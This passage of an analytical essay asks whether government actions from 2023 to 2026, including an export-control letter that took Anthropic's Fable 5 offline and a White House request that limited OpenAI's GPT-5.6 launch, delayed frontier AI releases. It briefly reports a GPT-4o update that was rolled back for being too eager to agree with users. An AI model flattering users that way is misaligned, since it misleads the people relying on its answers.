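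A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied throughout, but argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases only through a fair and transparent process set by statute. An order of doubtful legality kept a frontier model off the market for almost three weeks, because Anthropic would have risked prosecution by keeping the model available until a court ruled.

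### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

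OpenAI had already proposed a gradual rollout, according to Gizmodo, citing The Information. Lutnick then phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even that until other agencies had agreed. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 partners, and the government had to approve each one. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

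CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, according to the headline of Smillie (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

GPT-5.6 was released 13 days after its preview began, since a preview for 20 approved partners doesn't count as a release. The request delayed the release by 13 days if OpenAI would otherwise have opened the model to everyone on 26 June, and by about six if it would have spent a week on a gradual rollout anyway. In both cases customers everywhere had to wait, whereas the European delays didn't affect when models were first released elsewhere.

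### The four tests applied

| Action | Legal force | Trigger | Sanction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, from 15 August 2023 | Opening a service to the public in mainland China | Suspension of the service | Public chatbots opened later |
| India's first advisory | Doubtful | Offering an under-tested model to Indian users | Unclear | No known change |
| Letter to Anthropic | Yes, on a disputed legal basis | Giving foreign nationals access | Criminal and civil penalties | Fable 5 offline for 19 days |
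| Request to OpenAI | No | Launch of GPT-5.6 | None stated | Release up to 13 days later |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | No duty to take part | Planned release to trusted partners | None | No date change clearly due to the order alone |

China's Measures and the letter to Anthropic were binding limits. The letter's trigger was access by foreigners rather than release itself, but a company that sells worldwide and cannot check nationality cannot release a model without giving foreigners access.

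### Does a voluntary review bind?

The request to OpenAI was not binding under the legal tests, and the White House took the same position. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said that GPT-5.6 had received a "green light", but an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that Executive Order 14409 bars any mandatory licensing of AI releases.

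The order leaves federal agencies free to require licences under their existing powers. Its disclaimer provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, and another section leaves those powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of them to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The contrary view is that OpenAI had little real choice. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) concluded that, so soon after the Fable case, AI companies needed to keep the government happy. Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the order. He also said such a letter does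 not need sign-off from other departments, so a company might get very little warning.

By 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and nobody outside the government knew when it would return. OpenAI could see that refusing might lead to a similar outcome. A short preview with a promise of wider release was better than that, even though the company disliked the process.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI cooperated willingly. It began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before the letter to Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that it described its own case as voluntary, and Altman called the talks "very productive". But a company that needs the government's goodwill would probably say so either way. The White House also had a reason to deny giving permission, since requiring permission would have needed a legal basis.

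OpenAI would probably have shared the model without any threat, but it would have been much less likely to let officials approve its customers one by one. The request worked almost like a binding limit in those weeks because everyone had just seen the government use a power it could use again. The same request would have had far less effect a year earlier.

It is harder to judge whether this pressure has lasted. The White House finished the framework for voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline and invited companies to a briefing, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still had not published the document by 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check how long reviews were meant to take or what happened when officials found a problem.

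OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Its president, Greg Brockman, referred to a US government review. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) described the review as voluntary and explicitly not preclearance. Later that month Trump met the heads of the leading companies, and six of the companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concluded that the United States would stick with self-regulation. There would be stronger evidence that the reviews are voluntary if a developer declined one, launched a model with strong hacking abilities, and received no letter from the Commerce Department.

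## The launch record set against the government actions

Journalists reported the American interventions of June 2026 almost at once. If governments delayed any frontier model worldwide between 2023 and 2025, they did so with much less publicity. Launch dates are the natural place to start looking for such delays, but they provide only limited evidence.

### Twenty-eight launches in 33 months

| Release | Developer | Model | Days since previous launch |
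|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic | Claude 2 | 119 |
| 18 July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | 7 |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 111 |
| 8 February 2024 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 94 |
| 4 March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 25 |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 70 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 33 |
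| 13 August 2024 | xAI | Grok-2 | 21 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | 30 |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 40 |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 | 44 |
| 5 February 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 62 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI | Grok 3 | 12 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7 |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 3 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26 |
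| 5 April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 | 11 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 11 |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 36 |
| 9 July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 48 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 29 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53 |
| 13 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 45 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
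| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 17 |

Most of the OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog*, which covers its API, and its *Model Release Notes*, which cover ChatGPT. A model can reach the API later than ChatGPT. For example, OpenAI launched o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December 2024 but didn't add it to the API until 17 December. The date for GPT-5.1 is an API date, so it may be slightly late. For the other four companies, the table gives the day each announced that the public or paying developers could use the model.

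Choosing which launches to include takes some judgement. The table leaves out small variants, specialised coding models, GPT-4.1 (which OpenAI did not consider a frontier model) and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in stages. It includes Llama 2 because it was Meta's best model at the time, although GPT-4 was much more capable.

Four of the 28 launches took place in 2023, nine in 2024 and fifteen in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which includes other developers, counts about two models above 10²⁵ operations announced per month during 2024, and more than 30 in total by June 2025. Launches became more frequent while governments were adding promises, institutes and laws. That rules out a general freeze, but any of these models might have come out sooner without the government actions.

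### From each action to the next launch

| Government action | Date | Next launch in the table | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 21 July 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 108 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 7 |
| End of the Bletchley summit | 2 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | Grok-2 | 12 |
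| US AISI testing agreements | 29 August 2024 | o1-preview | 14 |
| AI Act's model duties begin | 2 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 5 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 |

The average gap is 22.5 days, and the median is 9.5. To judge whether that is long or short, one needs to know how long the wait would be from a day picked at random. The average interval between launches was about 37 days, but the average wait is not simply half of that, because a random day is more likely to fall in a long interval than in a short one. The correct formula is

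average wait = (sum of squared intervals) ÷ (2 × total days) = 62,891 ÷ 2,006 ≈ 31 days

The next launch came somewhat sooner after a government action than after a typical day. I don't read anything into the difference, because there are only eight actions and three of them share the same next launch. But there is no sign that companies paused launches each time a government acted.

The longest gap, 108 days, followed the White House commitments, which had no legal force. This was probably because almost no developer was ready to release a model better than GPT-4 in the autumn of 2023. Claude 2 and Llama 2 had come out in the ten days before the commitments. The commitments exempted models already on the market, but there is no evidence that Anthropic or Meta hurried for that reason.

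### Why a short gap proves little

The gap between a government's action and the next launch is not a delay, and either can be large while the other is zero.

The number of days between a government order and a model's launch doesn't measure how long the launch was delayed. Suppose a company has a model ready on 10 October, hears that the president will sign an order on 30 October, and waits to read it before launching on 6 November. The launch comes seven days after the order but was delayed by 27 days. If another company finishes its model 100 days after an order and launches it that same day, there is no delay.

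The actual launch of 6 November 2023 is slightly more informative than the gap alone. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) records that the company presented GPT-4 Turbo at its first developer conference. OpenAI had announced the conference date two months earlier and kept to it, so the order evidently did not disrupt the plan. This is not evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI could have planned with the order in mind.

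Several of the gaps also use the wrong date. SB 53 imposed no requirements on the day Newsom signed it, so Anthropic's launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that day is a coincidence that shows nothing about how the law works. The Executive Order's reporting duty began months after the order was signed.

GPT-5 is a better test, because OpenAI released it six days too late to get the AI Act's two extra years to comply. A company that badly wanted to avoid the duties would have tried hard to release the model a week earlier. Perhaps OpenAI couldn't, or perhaps the extra time mattered little to it, since its later models would have to comply anyway and nobody could fine it before August 2026. Either way, the duties do not seem to have determined the release date.

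If Executive Order 14110 had been holding models back, a burst of launches should have followed its revocation on 20 January 2025. Gemini 2.0 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 did all come out between 5 and 27 February, but this timing alone does not show that the order had delayed them.

But the order never required anyone to wait, so it is hard to see how revoking it would have let any model launch sooner. On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong and freely downloadable reasoning model, which gave American developers a good reason to hurry. Flagship launches also cluster when no government has just lifted a restriction, probably because companies respond to each other. Four fell within 28 days in November and December 2025.

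Without companies' internal schedules, researchers can look at how long companies tested their models. If a government slowed a launch without ordering a halt, it most likely did so through extra testing.

### Testing time went down

The longest preparation that OpenAI has described came before any of the government actions, and no government had asked for it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, reports that the company spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour with the help of adversarial testing. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make the model misbehave.

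Fourteen months later OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week, the Washington Post reported in 2024, citing three people familiar with the matter and a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Some safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests under OpenAI's new safety framework to meet that date, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

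The preparedness team member said a week had been enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised for weeks beforehand and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

In April the team member had agreed with OpenAI's leaders, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This plan meant that a bad result could change which model OpenAI released without forcing it to move the date. It was a reasonable precaution, but it also means that the launch date determined how much time there was for testing.

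OpenAI had promised the White House that it would test its models, and a White House spokeswoman said in response to the story that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* observed that the companies alone were responsible for ensuring that they did.

Testing time seems to have shrunk further the next year. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report of 11 April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to assess OpenAI's models. The newspaper's eight sources said such evaluations would normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one person testing o3, which came out five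 days after the report, as calling the haste "reckless".

The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two more specific complaints. OpenAI had committed to testing how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it (trained it further) for a harmful purpose, such as developing a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done so only with older, weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The second complaint was that testers often worked on checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, so they weren't always testing what OpenAI released.

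OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. It said that no standard required the fine-tuning tests, that it followed best practice, and that it disclosed what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation probably explains some of the reduction in testing time, and comparing "months" with "days" exaggerates it. GPT-4's six months covered a whole programme of improvements to the model, including training it to refuse requests, whereas the week for GPT-4o and the days for o3 covered only the time testers had with a nearly finished version. All four summaries also rely on a single newspaper story, so they don't corroborate each other.

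I think outside testers very likely had less time in 2025 than in early 2023, although nobody has published enough to calculate how much less. METR's experience offers some independent support. The nonprofit evaluator had access only to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for a week before the model's release in February 2025. UK AISI needed about a week for its lightest tests with a written report.

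If government actions were making companies wait, one would expect testing to get longer, or at least not to get shorter under competition. GPT-4o's short testing doesn't quite prove that the promises had no effect, since OpenAI might have tested it even less without them.

Held's statement hints that the White House commitments had some effect. According to the Sun Journal's text, OpenAI had carried out extensive tests to comply with them and initially held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work. She did not specify the features. One may have been Advanced Voice, which uses GPT-4o's ability to process sound directly. OpenAI's release notes list it under 24 September 2024, 134 days after the model came out. If the commitments caused any of that wait, they delayed part of a product but not the model itself, which came out on the day OpenAI had chosen.

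### Delays that companies explained themselves

Frontier developers do postpone releases, but their stated reasons usually have nothing to do with governments. The best-documented case is the open-weight model that OpenAI planned for June 2025, its first since GPT-2. That month Sam Altman postponed it, citing "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He then planned to launch it in the week of 14 July.

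Just before that week he postponed it again, this time without a new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that the team wanted more time to run safety tests and look further at "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained why a model that people can download needed extra care: "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI released it in two sizes on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). The second postponement had delayed the release by about three weeks.

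OpenAI could in principle have cited safety to conceal a regulatory reason for the delay. That is unlikely, because postponing the release past 1 August cost the model two extra years to comply with the AI Act. If Altman had been concerned about European rules, the obvious move would have been to launch in July as planned. He also had nothing to gain by hiding a government request, and good reason to mention one if he found it unreasonable.

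This episode is also an example of a visible delay, in which Altman gave a release date, missed it, explained why, and released the model later. No one has shown a similar sequence, with a government action as the explanation, for any of the 28 launches in the table.

Other waits had technical or commercial causes. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it let only one partner use the model's ability to read images while it prepared the feature for wider use. Developers got an API model that could read images on 6 November, 237 days after the announcement. OpenAI also put developers on a waiting list for the text version and warned that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained", meaning short of computing power. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, but Epoch AI still listed it as in training in its list of the largest models that summer.

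Companies have even withdrawn models on their own initiative. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and had reversed the change by 29 April because the model had become too eager to agree with users. In June it rolled back a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old, after its automatic monitoring detected an increase in problematic content.

### A launch under a company's own safety rules

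Claude Opus 4 is the clearest example of a frontier release that had to meet a safety condition. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of protection that become stricter as models become more dangerous. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, ASL-3, which it had never used before. ASL-3 requires stronger security for the model's weights and stronger safeguards against anyone seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

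Anthropic applied the stricter ASL-3 level to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

If the safeguards had not been ready, Anthropic's policy would have required it to delay the release or show that the model was safer than it feared. But Anthropic had written the policy, judged for itself whether the model met this condition, and could have amended the policy.

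It is unclear whether the safeguards delayed Opus 4. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the ordinary level of protection. If ASL-3 had delayed Opus 4 by several weeks, Anthropic could have released Sonnet 4 first, though it may have preferred to present the two together. The company has not given an earlier planned date for either model.

### The argument, premise by premise

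The argument against any government limit on release timing in these years is short:

1. None of the listed actions, as they stood in 2023–2025, gave a government the power to hold back a frontier launch.
2. There is no public evidence that a frontier launch moved because of one of them.
3. Therefore none of them bound release timing.

The listed actions are the White House commitments, Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley and Seoul pledges, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and California's legislation.

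If the conclusion means only that no company had a legal duty to wait, the first premise is nearly enough to support it. If it also means that no launch was delayed, the first premise is not enough, because companies sometimes comply with requests that have no legal force, as Google did over Bard and OpenAI did over GPT-5.6. The argument then also needs the premise, which people tend to leave unstated, that we would probably know by now if a government action had delayed a launch.

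#### Did governments really lack the power?

The first premise holds for the listed actions. SB 1047 would have made it false, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The AI Act is the hardest case, but the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model began only in August 2026.

The prospect of that power gave a provider planning an October 2025 release a reason to prepare its documents by the following August, but much less reason to postpone the launch, since it could sell the model in the meantime and finish the paperwork later. OpenAI, Google and Mistral did roughly this with their training-data summaries.

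The AI Act's powers don't refute the premise for launches before 2 August 2026. For launches since then, the premise is false if "hold back" includes ordering a model off the market, which the Commission can now do but has not yet done.

A more serious objection, I think, is that the premise covers only the listed actions, and the American government had other powers all along. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 with a letter under existing export control law rather than a new AI statute. It could have tried the same thing in 2024, on the same disputed legal basis. The argument therefore shows only that none of the measures governments adopted for frontier AI gave them a new way to stop a launch. It leaves open whether Washington could have stopped one in those years with older powers. If an official had telephoned a company, its lawyers might have had those powers in mind,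 but there is no evidence that any official did.

#### Would we know about a delay?

The second premise is true, as far as the public evidence shows. How much we can infer from it depends on the length of the delay. A month's delay to a flagship model involves hundreds of employees and breaks promises to customers, and competitors notice it. Even most people inside the company might not notice a delay of three days.

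Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose one starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some listed action delayed a launch by a month or more, and that a delay this long would become public 80% of the time. If nothing becomes public, the chance falls to

(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) ≈ 5%

If a three-day delay has the same starting probability but only a 5% chance of becoming public, the same calculation gives about 19%, barely below the starting probability. The absence of reports is therefore good evidence against long delays but very weak evidence against short ones.

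If the government had caused a long delay, somebody would probably have told reporters, so 80% seems a reasonable estimate. People inside OpenAI told reporters about a party invitation and a rushed week of tests. Those sources spoke because they thought the company was moving too fast, so they might not have wanted to expose a government that had slowed it down. But company executives and opponents of SB 1047 and the Executive Order would have had a motive to reveal the delay.

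But a company that wanted to stay on good terms with the testing institutes would have gained little by complaining that UK AISI had delayed a launch by a week.

#### What if companies planned the delay from the start?

A company that expects a new requirement can build the compliance work into its schedule, so that no date slips and nobody inside the company thinks of it as a delay. Neither the launch table nor the lack of leaks can rule this out.

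The reports about testing are evidence against the idea that OpenAI, at least, lengthened its release schedule to prepare for the AI Act. In the spring of 2025, only months before the Act's duties were due to begin, the company was reportedly giving testers less time. Testers should have noticed if the schedule had been getting longer. The evidence for GPT-5 is less clear, since OpenAI worked with UK AISI on the model's safeguards for about three months before launch. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Act encouraged this work or whether OpenAI would have launched sooner without it.

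Outsiders usually know only a model's launch date. This objection would be much easier to test if developers also published three other dates: the end of training, the start of safety testing on a near-final version, and the first planned release. If the time between the end of training and the launch grew after a rule came in, and only for models the rule covered, planned delay would be the best explanation.

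#### Did governments act through the companies' frameworks?

The last objection is that, although no government held back a launch directly, government actions may have delayed one through the safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. Governments pressed companies to adopt these frameworks, which can require safeguards before release, and safeguards can take time.

For government actions to have limited a release through a company's framework, they must have led the company to adopt the framework, and the framework must have limited the release. The link between governments and frameworks is strongest for companies that published theirs around the Seoul deadline, such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but none of these three is known to have held back a model under its framework. The link between a framework and a release is strongest for Anthropic, which applied ASL-3 to Claude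 Opus 4, but its policy predates Seoul by eight months.

Anthropic's policy went considerably beyond what the company had promised the White House. Government pressure may well have affected when the policy appeared and how detailed it was, though, because Anthropic published it two months after making those commitments and weeks before Bletchley, when governments were already paying close attention.

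The objection holds only if Anthropic wrote its policy largely because of government pressure and the ASL-3 safeguards delayed Claude Opus 4's release. The first condition is partly plausible. The only evidence for the second is that building safeguards takes time.
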